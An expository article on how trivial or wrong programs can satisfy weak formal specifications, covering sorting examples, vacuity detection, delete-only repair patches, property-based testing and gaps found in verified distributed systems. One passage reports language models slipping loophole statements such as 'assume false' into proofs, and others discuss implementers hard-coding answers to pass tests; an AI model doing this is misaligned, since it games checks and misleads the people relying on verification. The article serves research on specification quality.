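# Searching for trivial or wrong programs that satisfy a formal specification

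## How a wrong program can pass a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves correctly on every input it may receive. Testing, the usual alternative, runs the program on only some inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof needs an exact statement of what "correctly" means, called the program's specification, which somebody has to write in a logical language that a machine can process. A verifier is a tool that checks a proof that a program meets its specification on every allowed input.

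A verifier checks a program only against the written specification, not against what the specification's author intended. If a specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be sorted, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass, since an empty list is sorted. One way to find such gaps is to have a generator, called the attacker, propose wrong programs and have the verifier check each one against the specification. The attacker works separately from the implementer, the person or model that writes the program meant for use. A program that verifies but doesn't do what the author intended is called an admitted wrong program, and each one shows something the author forgot to write down.

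### What a proof establishes

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) distinguishes four things that people often conflate when they talk about "verified code". The documentation describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and the specification states this in a formal language. The code is what runs. The proof shows that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification matches the documentation.

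Most specifications here consist of a precondition, which is what the program may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which is what must be true of its outputs. This form goes back to a logic Tony Hoare published in 1969. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks the two parts with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`, and Verus adds similar features to the Rust language. Both tools use an automatic solver for the logical reasoning. In Lean, a proof assistant, a person or a model builds the proof from commands and Lean checks it.

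In the notation of *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), a specification S is a pair (P, Q). P(x) is the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) is the postcondition relating x to an output y, where y includes any changes the program makes to memory. Verifying a program M against S guarantees only that Q(x, M(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. The guarantee does not cover what M does on other inputs, or how much time or memory it uses unless the specification limits them. It also depends on the verifier and the compiler being free of relevant errors.

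When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier checks the call using only the called method's specification, not its body. If a sorting method's specification requires only that the output be sorted, the verifier can't prove in the calling method that the output contains the same elements as the input, even if the body is a correct quicksort.

### Allowed outputs

For a given input x, the outputs that a specification permits form a set:

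A_S(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

A program verifies if, for every allowed input, its output lies somewhere in that set. Where in the set makes no difference to the verifier. Silva and colleagues sort specifications by the size of the set:

- A specification is strong if at least one input satisfies the precondition and A_S(x) has exactly one member for every allowed x.
- It is weak if A_S(x) has more than one member for some allowed x.
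- It is vacuous if no input satisfies the precondition.
- It is infeasible if A_S(x) is empty for some allowed x.

(The definitions presuppose deterministic programs. A randomised program can give two outputs on one input all by itself, and then differing outputs no longer point to two different programs.)

A specification is vacuous if its precondition allows no inputs. For example, if the precondition requires n to be both above 10 and below 5, no value of n qualifies, so every program verifies. This mistake tends to be harder to notice than an infeasible specification, which no program can meet.

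Silva and colleagues found a method with a weak specification in a public collection of Dafny programs. The method is supposed to compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. So A_S(x) contains every non-negative integer for every ladder, and a body consisting of `result := 0` verifies. On a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

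Weakness in this sense depends only on the specification, and it isn't always a fault. For example, an author who wants to find a word in a text may accept the position of any occurrence. But if the task has only one right answer per input, a weak specification permits at least one wrong answer.

A strong specification can also be wrong, because the only member of A_S(x) can be an incorrect output. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), a paper on machine translation between verified languages, gives an example in its appendix. The Dafny original defines a function R with R(0) = 0, where R(n) is R(n−1) − n if R(n−1) exceeds n, and R(n−1) + n otherwise. The model's Verus translation has the postcondition r = n(n+1)/2. Both give 0, 1, 3 and 6 for the first four values, but at n = 4 the original gives 2 and the translation gives 10. The translated program verifies against a strong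 specification, but that specification describes a different function. Searching for a second permitted output would not reveal the error, so somebody has to compare the one permitted output with the original.

A specification can also be wrong because it rejects correct programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write Verus specifications, includes a case where a model wrote an over-complicated condition that rejected correct solutions. Searching for wrong programs that pass does not reveal this fault, which shows up when a correct program fails.

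### A sorting function, clause by clause

Sorting is the standard example in this field. The Dafny specification below has five clauses. In it, |a| is the length of a, and a multiset records which values occur and how often.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]  // 1 sorted
  ensures |b| == |a|                                        // 2 same length
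  ensures forall v :: v in b ==> v in a                     // 3 nothing new
  ensures forall v :: v in a ==> v in b                     // 4 nothing missing
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)                        // 5 equal counts
```

If the specification contains only clause 1, `b := []` verifies, because the clause applies to all pairs of positions in the output and an empty list has no pairs. Any fixed sorted list would also verify.

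Clause 2 rules out returning the empty list unless the input is empty. A program that returns one zero per input element still passes, giving [0,0,0] on [3,1,2]. The specification now fixes the output's length and order but not its values, so infinitely many outputs remain.

Clause 3 requires the output values to come from the input. A program can satisfy it by repeating the first element, which turns [3,1,2] into [3,3,3]. The allowed outputs for [3,1,2] are the ten sorted lists of length three over the values 1, 2 and 3: [1,1,1], [1,1,2], [1,1,3], [1,2,2], [1,2,3], [1,3,3], [2,2,2], [2,2,3], [2,3,3] and [3,3,3]. Only [1,2,3] is the intended answer. In general, a list of length n with k distinct values has C(n+k−1, n) allowed outputs, where C denotes the binomial coefficient.

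Clause 4 requires every input value to appear in the output. On [3,1,2] this leaves only [1,2,3], and an author who tries a few lists like that one might well consider the specification finished. On [3,1,3], however, two outputs satisfy it, [1,1,3] and [1,3,3]. A wrong program now has to do more to satisfy the specification, but it still can. It can collect the distinct values, sort them, and pad the front with copies of the smallest until the length is right, which gives [1,1,3] on [3,1,3]. Its answer is correct whenever no value other than the smallest is repeated, so a test suite made of lists without duplicates would never catch it. Longer inputs can allow many more outputs. A list of n elements with k distinct values allows C(n−1, k−1), which is 126 for ten elements with five distinct values.

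Clause 5 fixes the specification by requiring every value to occur equally often in the input and output. Only one sorted list meets this requirement for a given input. Clauses 2, 3 and 4 follow from clause 5, so the author could delete them.

That uniqueness also depends on the ordering. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language whose compiler uses a language model to write the implementations. It defines sorting through permutations of the input, which has the same effect as clause 5, and the model must show that ≤ is a total order on the integers before it can show that sorting has a unique result. If customer records are sorted by surname alone, two people named Smith may come out in either order, so the specification is weak again, and its author has to decide whether that matters.

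Small changes in the task change which clauses are enough. Aggarwal and colleagues give a specification for removing duplicates from a sorted list, which requires the output to be strictly increasing and to contain the same values as the input (clauses 3 and 4). Those two clauses weren't enough for sorting, but they are enough here because a strictly increasing list can't repeat anything. Without clause 4, however, a program that returns the empty list would pass again. Bursuc and colleagues found omissions in their own benchmark. When they checked a random sample of the specifications that language models had translated for it, a handful admitted trivial solutions because either the translation or the human author had left something out.

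### Degenerate implementations

Most of the wrong programs above do almost nothing. These degenerate implementations are easy to write and usually easy to prove, so it is natural to try them first. The common ones expose different gaps in a specification.

- A constant, such as zero. It passes when the postcondition restricts the output without relating it to the input, as with the ladder. Aggarwal and colleagues use a more extreme case to instruct their attacker, a function for powers of two whose only postcondition is `result == result`.
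- An empty output. Clauses of the form "every element of the output is such-and-such" all hold of an empty list. If it passes, the author has probably left out the length, or a clause to stop data from disappearing. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes a Dafny specification with exactly this omission, a missing constraint on the length of the output array.
- The input, returned unchanged. This passes when the specification protects the data but doesn't demand the change. With clause 5 alone, a sorting routine may return any of the six arrangements of [3,1,2], including the one it received.
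- A no-op, the counterpart for programs that alter memory and return nothing. Suppose a deposit routine has to leave an account balance that is not negative. If the precondition already guarantees a non-negative balance, doing nothing meets the requirement.
- Hard-coded cases: correct answers for a few inputs and filler for the rest. These pass when a specification is really a list of examples, or covers only some of the situations that can arise. A search method in *VeriEquivBench* had a postcondition for successful searches only, so after a failed search the returned index could have been anything.
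- An endless loop, which tests whether the verifier demands termination at all.

Bursuc and colleagues withheld their benchmark's unit tests from the models that wrote the programs to guard against hard-coding, on the grounds that a model can easily design an implementation to pass them.

Whether such crude candidates work depends on how the specification fails. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of language models trained to write verified Dafny, gives a rough idea of these failures. Of 115 failures examined from one small model, 60 involved a specification weaker than the reference and only 4 involved a trivial one (three had the postcondition `true`, one a self-equality). Any degenerate implementation satisfies a trivial postcondition, but it may not satisfy one that is merely weaker than intended. In *Verus-SpecGym*, for example, a model had to specify that paired numbers share no common factor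 but wrote instead that they are not both even, which accepts the pair (3, 6). A constant output might still fail the other clauses of a specification like that. The attacker would need a program that builds pairs properly and then picks a bad one, similar to the padded sort under clause 4.

### Why an endless loop can satisfy anything

Hoare's logic, in its standard form, proves partial correctness, which means that if the precondition holds at the start and the program finishes, then the postcondition holds at the end. A program that never finishes on any input is therefore partially correct for every postcondition, even `false`.

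The proof rule for loops leads mechanically to the same result. The rule requires an invariant, a statement that every pass through the loop preserves. After the loop, the proof can use the invariant and the fact that the loop's condition is now false. If the condition is `true`, the proof can therefore use "`true` is false", a contradiction from which any postcondition follows.

A program meant to find the square root of a number a could consist of a loop that does nothing while the square of a variable x differs from a. If the loop ends, x² equals a, so under partial correctness the program can be proved to find exact square roots. But it runs forever unless x held a root at the start.

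Total correctness also requires the program to finish on every allowed input. The proof then needs a loop variant, a quantity that shrinks with each pass and can't shrink forever, such as a non-negative integer. In an ordinary sorting loop, the number of elements still to place works. The do-nothing loop changes nothing, so no quantity shrinks and the proof fails. Silva and colleagues report that Dafny accepts a method only if it terminates whenever the precondition holds, so an attacker can't use an endless loop there. Total correctness sets no time limit, however, so a program that would take a thousand years to finish can still meet it.

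### Gaps, loopholes and ordinary bugs

If a verifier rejects a wrong program because its output violates the postcondition, the program has an ordinary bug and verification has worked. A wrong program can also pass verification, for two quite different reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues call both misalignment but distinguish between them.

A wrong program can pass because of a gap in the specification, which may miss an edge case or permit a trivial program that the author didn't intend. The proof is then genuine, and even a flawless verifier would accept the program. A program that doesn't meet the specification as written can also pass through a loophole, a feature of the proof tool that lets it through. The best-known loophole is the statement `assume false`. An `assume` statement makes the verifier take something as given from that point on, and anything follows from a falsehood. Programmers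 use it in debugging to set aside one part of a proof while they work on another. Other tools have similar features. Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets a programmer mark a lemma as an axiom or switch off verification for a method.

Language models do exploit such features when nothing stops them. In one experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, the models included a Verus debugging statement that permits infinite loops. A text search can find these constructs, since there are only a few and their spellings are fixed, but it cannot reveal that a sorting specification does not account for duplicates.

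Whether a flaw in a specification is a gap or a loophole can depend on who introduced it. An implementer that replaces the postcondition with `true` is tampering, and the remedy is to lock the specification, as Bursuc and colleagues did. If the specification's author wrote `true`, the flaw is a gap, and an implementer that returns zero has done nothing improper. Bursuc and colleagues inspected random samples of successful outputs by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. They did not count trivial solutions to weak Dafny specifications as cheating; those solutions were correct for the task as written.

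Preconditions can also hide a gap. Verus requires proof that arithmetic won't overflow, so translators often add an upper limit on the input. In their instructions to the model that compares translations with originals, Aggarwal and colleagues accept a limit of 47 for a Fibonacci function and reject a limit of 5. With a limit of 5, a table of six numbers would verify as a complete implementation.

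### The steps of an attack

To attack a specification, the attacker first receives the specification and writes a program that it expects to be wrong, along with whatever proof the verifier needs. The proof can be hard to write. For the padded sort, the attacker would have to find loop invariants about distinct values and lengths. If it can't, the verifier will reject the program even though the specification allows it.

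The verifier then checks the proposal against the unaltered specification, with the known loopholes blocked. Otherwise, the proposal might pass only because it uses `assume false`.

Deciding whether the program is actually wrong requires an oracle, meaning whatever decides that an output is wrong: a test, a reference program, a fuller specification or a person. With a reference program, the natural evidence is a separating input, an allowed input on which the two programs give different outputs, such as [3,1,3] for the padded sort. A difference proves that the specification is weak (later tools turn this into a formal check), but it doesn't show which output is wrong, or whether either is. For example, two programs may put two Smiths in a different order without either being wrong. An endless loop produces no output to compare, so the oracle needs a time limit, though a time limit can't distinguish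 an endless loop from a slow program.

Aggarwal and colleagues search for wrong programs without an oracle. They prompt a model for trivial solutions, typically one to five lines that return a constant, and discard the specification if any of them verifies. This is reasonable when the tasks are substantial enough that no such program could be correct, but it would discard a good specification for a task whose correct answer is a constant.

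The report of a confirmed find gives the specification's author the wrong program, the input, the program's output and the correct output. It has to arrive before anyone relies on the implementer's proof. If the implementer writes a correct program under a weak specification, verification succeeds without revealing the gap. A wrong program can then pass later, when somebody rewrites the code for speed or a different model takes over and submits the first program that verifies.

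## Early checks for specifications that pass too easily, 1997 to 2019

In the 1990s, hardware engineers were already looking for specifications that pass too easily. They used model checking, which explores every reachable state of a finite model of a circuit to determine whether a given property holds. If the property fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, an execution that violates the property. If the property passes, the model checker doesn't show why, and it may have passed for a bad reason.

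### Passing for the wrong reason

Suppose a circuit must eventually service every request. In temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, this property is written G(request ⇒ F serviced), where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The property also holds in a model that never produces a request, because an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. A vacuous specification, by contrast, has a precondition that no input satisfies. The request property is sensible, and another circuit could satisfy it by servicing the requests it receives.

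In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh proposed an efficient way to detect vacuous passes for a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more expressive properties in 1999. The basic method is to replace one part of the property and run the model checker again. If the property passes no matter what replaces that part, the part did not affect the result.

Nobody can try every replacement, but one is enough when the part occurs only once in the property. Making "F serviced" easier to satisfy can only make the whole property easier to satisfy, so the hardest thing to put there is `false`. If the property passes even then, it passes with anything. For "request", on the other side of the implication, the hardest replacement is `true`. The two replacements test for different things:

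- G(request ⇒ false) holds only if no request ever occurs. If it passes, so did the original, for want of requests.
- G(true ⇒ F serviced) holds if the circuit keeps performing the service whether or not anyone asks. If it passes, the request signal plays no part.

A failed check is also useful, because it gives the engineer a concrete example of the property at work. The counterexample to the first altered property is an execution that contains a request, and since the original property holds, the circuit goes on to service that request. Later algorithms that did these checks for CTL, a common temporal logic, took very little longer than plain model checking, and occasionally took less time.

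Some vacuous passes don't need an engineer's attention. For example, a property about error handling passes vacuously in a design that deliberately leaves the error input unconnected. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the people verifying a system did not regard all the detected cases as problems. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms, so an engineer can wait a long time for results of no interest.

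*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes the technique as applying mutations to the formulas of a specification. The system stays fixed, whereas an attacker would change the program to fit the existing specification. In the sorting example, suppose the specification requires only a sorted output and the implementer has written a correct sorting routine. Replacing the comparison between elements with `false` makes the property fail, because real outputs have two or more elements, so the check finds nothing vacuous. Yet the specification still allows a program that returns an empty list. The substitution would expose that program if someone had written it, but it doesn't reveal this gap in the specification while the implementation is correct.

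### Have I written enough properties?

Vacuity detection examines properties one at a time. By the late 1990s, the lists of properties for industrial designs had grown so long that engineers lost track of them, and they usually judged whether a list was complete by reading it. A method from 1999 compares the circuit with everything the properties allow.

The method first model-checks the circuit against all the properties joined into one formula. It then turns the formula into a tableau, a state machine that is as permissive as the formula allows. Since the circuit satisfies the formula, the tableau can imitate every step the circuit takes. The comparison looks for the reverse, places where the tableau can go and the circuit can't:

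- a starting state that the properties allow but the circuit doesn't have;
- a reachable state of the tableau with no counterpart in the circuit;
- a step between two states that the properties allow but the circuit never takes.

If all three searches come up empty, the circuit and the tableau match step for step, and the properties describe the circuit's observable behaviour completely. (A fourth search, for several circuit states that correspond to one tableau state, can reveal redundancy in the circuit.)

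The worked example is an arbiter, a small circuit that grants access to one of two requesters and alternates between them when both request it. In one test, the property list lacked the rule against granting both requests at once, and a faulty arbiter passed model checking. The comparison then produced a state that the properties allowed, in which both grants were active. In another test, a faulty arbiter passed because the rule about alternating had been weakened, and the comparison produced a step in which the same requester is granted access twice while both are requesting it.

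The comparison produces behaviour that the specification permits but the implementation lacks, which is very close to a wrong program that the specification would accept. The engineer has to decide whether the properties are too loose or the designer forgot to build something. The comparison also needs the circuit and the tableau in memory together, which limited it to smaller circuits than model checking could handle. Because most specifications leave things open on purpose, much of what it reports can be irrelevant.

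A second coverage method, developed independently at about the same time, computes the percentage of states in which changing an observable signal would leave the specification true. This is a form of mutation applied to the implementation, and it came years before tools mutated verified programs.

### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

Model checking starts from an existing design, whereas reactive synthesis constructs a controller from the specification alone. The controller must meet the specification whatever happens in its environment, which is everything it cannot control. The algorithm may return any controller that the specification allows, so a gap in the specification can lead directly to a faulty controller.

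Most tasks are impossible in a completely hostile environment, so the specification usually takes the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the controller satisfies these guarantees". For example, a robot might have to carry parcels through an automatic door repeatedly. Two assumptions are that the door keeps opening from time to time and that it never opens while something stands in front of it. The guarantee is that the robot keeps making deliveries.

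The intended controller waits to one side and drives through when the door opens. Another controller parks the robot permanently in front of the door. The door must then either stay closed, which breaks the first assumption, or open onto the robot, which breaks the second. The "if" part is false in both cases, so the implication is true and the robot meets its specification without delivering any parcels.

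The trick from vacuity detection also works here. The specification's author replaces the guarantee with `false` and runs synthesis again. No controller can satisfy `false`, so any controller the synthesis tool returns must satisfy the specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption. In this example, the tool would return the parked robot. If the tool finds that no such controller exists, then no controller can force a violation from the start, though one might still be able to force it later if the environment makes a move that allows it.

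The author can then repair the assumptions so that no behaviour of the robot makes them impossible to satisfy, or require the controller always to leave the environment some way of satisfying them. The second repair rules out the parked robot directly, but it goes beyond the simple "if... then" form and so may need a different synthesis algorithm.

### Patches that only delete

Software developers usually have tests instead of a formal specification, and a test suite can also be too easy to pass. This happened in automatic program repair, where a generate-and-validate system takes a buggy program and a set of tests, produces many candidate patches, and accepts one when the patched program passes the tests. The best known of these systems was GenProg, which searches for patches with genetic programming. Slides on such systems by Qi and colleagues list a 2012 GenProg paper with the claim in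 its title that it fixed 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for the systems GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even for the inputs in the test suite. Qi and colleagues traced this to errors in the infrastructure that evaluated the patches. Because the fault was in the checking, as when a verifier accepts a bad proof, it is little evidence about the quality of the tests.

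The other finding is relevant to the tests. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect, and each amounted to a single modification that deleted functionality. For example, suppose an image viewer crashes on a file with a malformed header, and the test for the bug checks only that the program doesn't crash on that file. Removing the code that reads the header stops the crash. If no other test depends on the header, the whole suite passes, even though the viewer can no longer read information that its users need.

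Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. According to a later version of their *Analysis*, Kali produced at least as many test-passing patches as the three earlier systems, and at least as many correct ones.

Kali serves as a control experiment. If a tool that can only remove functionality does as well as tools that search for real repairs, passing these test suites is not evidence of a repair. Weak tests and weak repair tools probably both contributed to this result, though the comparison can't separate them. The tests accepted deletions, and the more elaborate searches rarely found anything better. Some of Kali's patches were correct, so someone still had to examine each patch to tell whether it was.

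The same version of the paper reports a smaller gap for ClearView, a system that patches running programs using invariants learned from their normal behaviour. It patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, and at least 4 of those patches were correct.

### A programmer who obeys maliciously

Kali's deletions passed because of accidental gaps in the tests. An adversary who reads the tests first can do more. *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), a post on the programming website F# for Fun and Profit, describes an imaginary developer, lazy and often malicious, who writes whatever code will pass the current tests.

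The task is to add two numbers. The first test expects 3 from 1 and 2, so the developer returns 3 for those inputs and 0 for all others. A second test expects 4 from 2 and 2, and the developer adds another special case. The developer can do the same for each new example. Random inputs prevent this, but then the test needs the right answer, and the obvious way to compute it is with `+`, the operation being tested.

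The tester therefore uses properties, statements that should hold for all inputs, and a program checks each one on randomly generated numbers. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced this method, called property-based testing, with a Haskell tool named QuickCheck. Each property rules out some wrong programs but not others. In the table below, f(x, y) is the output of the program that is supposed to add x and y.

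| Program for f(x, y) | f(x, y) = f(y, x) | Adding 1 twice equals adding 2 | Adding 0 changes nothing | f(x, f(y, z)) = f(f(x, y), z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y − x | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| x × y | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| always 0 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| x + y if either is below 10, otherwise x × y | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| x + y with 5 and 7 swapped | passes | passes | passes | passes |

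The tester in the post begins with the first two properties, which together exclude subtraction and multiplication. The developer then writes a program that always returns 0, which passes because neither property ties the output to the input, so the tester adds the third. The second and third properties only ever add 0, 1 or 2, so the developer's next program adds correctly whenever either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. This program fails the fourth property, associativity, after 38 random tests. The testing tool reduces the failure to a small case with 8, 2 and 10, where one grouping gives 100 and the other gives 20.

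The post suggests that one could even define addition by properties of this kind. These four aren't enough, because the program in the last row (which is not from the post) has all of them and makes 2 + 3 equal 7. It swaps 5 and 7 in its inputs, adds, and swaps them again in the result. Requiring that adding 1 always give the next integer would exclude this program, since it makes 4 + 1 equal 7. Only ordinary addition satisfies that requirement together with associativity and the rule for 0.

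A later post, *The Return of the Enterprise Developer From Hell*, uses wrong programs to discover what the specification should be. The task is run-length encoding, which turns "aaabb" into the pairs (a, 3) and (b, 2). The developer first returns an empty output, so the tester requires every input character to appear in the output. The developer then lists each character separately with a count of 1, so the tester forbids neighbouring pairs with the same character. Next, the developer lists each distinct character once, still with a count of 1, and the tester requires the counts to add up to the length of the input. Finally, the developer merges separate runs of the same letter, and the tester requires a reversed input to give a reversed output.

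The post leaves open whether these four properties are enough. They aren't, because a program can find the right runs but attach the counts in reverse order, so that "aaab" becomes (a, 1) and (b, 3). A better requirement is that expanding the pairs reproduces the input. If every count is also at least 1 and neighbouring pairs have different characters, only one output is possible.

One of the wrong encoders, which lists every character separately, also violates the rule against equal neighbours. It still passed 100 random tests and then 10,000, because the random strings almost never contained the same character twice in a row. A verifier wouldn't have this problem, because a proof covers every allowed input. When a wrong program passes random tests, the property may be too weak, or the tests may simply not have included an input that reveals the violation.

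### Enumerating the alternatives

The malicious developer approach relies on a person to think of wrong programs. *FitSpec* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) automates this search for Haskell functions. It takes a correct function and a set of properties, produces altered versions of the function, and tests each one against the properties. Braquehais and Runciman call a set of properties complete if no other function satisfies all of them, which corresponds to a strong specification.

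FitSpec makes each mutant by changing the original program's output on a short, explicit list of inputs. It doesn't use the source code, which most mutation tools edit, for example by changing `>=` to `>`. FitSpec generates mutants in order of size, counting both the number of exceptions and the size of the values involved, so the first surviving mutant it reports is also the simplest.

This way of building mutants never produces equivalent mutants, because every exception changes an output. By contrast, when Braquehais and Runciman ran MuCheck, which edits source code, on a sorting function with a full set of properties, one of its 13 mutants survived because it only swapped two cases in the code and behaved exactly like the original.

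FitSpec's first example is a sort function with five properties, which require an ordered result with the same length and members as the input and the smallest element in front. FitSpec tried 4,000 mutants, and three survived by satisfying every property. The smallest survivor sorts everything correctly except [0, 0, 1], for which it returns [0, 1, 1]. It passes because the properties don't check how many times each element occurs, the same gap that lets the padded sort pass. This survivor is easier to understand than the padded sort because it gives only one wrong answer. Once the user adds a property about counts, no mutant survives, and FitSpec lists the older properties that may now be redundant.

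In a longer example, Braquehais and Runciman wrote eight properties for a library of set operations, and the tool found that 49 of 750 mutants survived. The smallest survivor treated {0} as a subset of the empty set. They realised that no property required the subset test to return false, so they replaced two weak properties with an exact definition. The next survivor returned {1} when deleting 0 from the empty set. The property for deletion required the deleted element to be gone but didn't restrict the rest of the set. After they strengthened the properties for deletion and insertion, no mutants survived.

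Adding a property that excludes only the reported mutant is less effective than defining the full result. For a function that lists the ways to divide a set into parts, 2,542 mutants survived at first, and the smallest mutant returned no divisions for the empty set. After Braquehais and Runciman added a property requiring at least one division, 459 mutants still survived. They eliminated the rest only when they wrote a property stating exactly which divisions belong in the answer.

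A major limitation of FitSpec is that its mutants differ from the original function on only a finite list of inputs, so it never generates a function that is wrong everywhere. For sorting, Braquehais and Runciman tried a single property: sorting a list with x added must give the same result as inserting x into the sorted list. FitSpec reported that none of 4,000 mutants satisfied it. But a function that sorts correctly and then appends the largest possible number to every result also satisfies this property. The property relates the output for each list to the output for a list one element longer, so it rules out functions that are wrong on only a few inputs but can admit one that is wrong in the same way on every input.

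FitSpec can miss constant functions for the same reason. For a function that merges two heaps (a data structure that keeps the smallest element at hand), it reported the single property merge(a, merge(b, c)) = merge(b, merge(a, c)) as apparently complete. But a merge that always returns an empty heap also has this property, and it is the kind of degenerate implementation that an attacker would try first. Users can supply such functions by hand, and Braquehais and Runciman propose generating constant functions automatically. They call the tool's results "apparent" because more mutants or more tests might change them.

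FitSpec has the opposite problem when several answers are acceptable, because it treats the original function as the only correct one. If a function finds a shortest path in a network and two paths are equally short, FitSpec counts a mutant that returns the other path as wrong, even though the mutant's survival is not evidence against the properties.

### Properties against planted bugs

An experienced programmer can also write the wrong programs by planting realistic mistakes. In *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020) did this with a binary search tree, which stores values under ordered keys. He wrote eight faulty versions of its operations and tested several kinds of property against all of them. In one version, inserting a key discards the rest of the tree. In another, combining two trees works except that it sometimes keeps the wrong value when both contain the same key.

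Validity properties, which require only that each operation return a properly ordered tree, missed five of the eight bugs. Hughes points out that these properties would all pass if every operation that returns a tree returned the empty one, or if insertion deleted the key. Together, the postconditions caught all eight bugs, though some missed bugs individually. One checks that a key is present after insertion, and the buggy version that discards the rest of the tree satisfies it because it keeps the new key.

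The same bug got past a metamorphic property, which compares the results of two related calls. Deleting one key and then inserting another should give the same tree as inserting first and then deleting. With the faulty insertion, both orders leave a tree containing only the new key, so the property holds even though both results are wrong. Together, the metamorphic properties caught every bug, but Hughes warns that nothing guarantees such a group is complete.

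Restricting a property to convenient inputs weakens it further. For example, the order of two insertions into a tree doesn't matter if the keys differ. Hughes shows that a property stated only for that case misses bugs that the full property catches, because it leaves out what should happen when the second insertion overwrites the first. Test data can unintentionally have a similar effect. With QuickCheck's ordinary integers, two random keys were equal in only about 3.3% of cases, and a random key was absent from the tree almost 80% of the time.

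Model-based properties did best. They convert the tree to a sorted list, perform the corresponding operation on the list, and compare the results. One such property per operation caught every bug in that operation, after an average of 5.8 random tests, compared with 56 for metamorphic properties and 77 for postconditions. These properties specify the operations completely, but somebody has to write a simpler version of each operation, and for a complicated program that version may resemble the implementation and contain the same mistakes.

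Testing with eight bugs in one data structure can't show that a set of properties excludes every wrong program, and the ranking might differ for other code. For the operation that combines two trees, Hughes also gives an argument that doesn't depend on a list of bugs. It uses two properties. The first is that combining the empty tree with t gives t. The second is that inserting a key into the first tree before combining gives the same contents as inserting it afterwards. By induction on the size of the first tree, these properties determine the contents of every result, provided that insertions alone can build every tree. Hughes tests that assumption separately on the trees that deletion and combination produce.

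## Verified systems whose specifications allowed broken code, 2017 to 2024

Hughes tested his properties against bugs he had planted in one small data structure. Between 2017 and 2024, several researchers looked for the same kinds of gap in much larger programs that already had machine-checked proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs, each 20,000 to 54,000 lines long, that keep copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi implement protocols that keep the copies consistent even when servers crash. Chapar is a key-value store with weaker guarantees about the order in which users see changes.

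Fonseca and colleagues read the source code and documentation, noted what each system assumed, and guessed where an assumption might fail. They also ran the servers under a fuzzer, a tool that randomly duplicated or reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they checked the systems for bugs known from unverified ones. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the protocols.

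Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. For instance, Verdi's servers assumed that one read from a network connection would return a whole request, and crashed when a read returned only part of one. The researchers also counted a crash in code generated from Verdi's verified part as a shim-layer bug. That code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, which the proof allowed because it didn't limit memory use.

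Three more bugs were in the tools around the verifier, not in a specification. If the prover crashed, one of these bugs made IronFleet's build tool report success for any program, even one asserting `false`.

The last two bugs were in specifications, and neither had yet caused a server to behave incorrectly. One was in a test client for Chapar, in which a user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also see the photo, so the client should have checked that the photo was there. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which can never fail because the check runs only when the post reads "Uploaded".

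Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the protocols were so reliable because a verified component can violate an intended property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching one. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, but they warn against a direct comparison because those systems have many more features and users.

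### Seven lines of IronFleet

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Suppose a client sends a request to add 1 to a counter, and the servers execute it, but the network loses their reply. The client can't distinguish a lost reply from a lost request, so it sends the request again. If the servers execute the second copy, the counter goes up by 2. Servers usually prevent this by having each client number its requests and skipping any they have already executed. This guarantee is known as exactly-once execution.

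IronFleet's servers detected duplicate requests, but their specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the detection with a patch that changed seven lines, and the patched servers still passed verification.

Fonseca and colleagues also confirmed the gap without using a wrong program. IronFleet comes with a small counter application that has its own specification. They combined this specification with IronFleet's and proved in Dafny that the counter could be in any state after a single counter operation.

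IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution, but they did not consider this a bug. IronFleet promises linearizability, which means roughly that each operation appears to take effect at one moment between the request and the reply. In their view, linearizability doesn't include exactly-once execution, and the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. They said they already knew about the omission and added a comment to the source code to make it clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such servers to execute each request once.

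The patch proves that the specification requires less than the servers actually do, but it can't settle the disagreement over whether that is a fault, because the people judging it had different expectations. The comment was useful either way, since a user who relied on the word "verified" might well have assumed the stronger guarantee.

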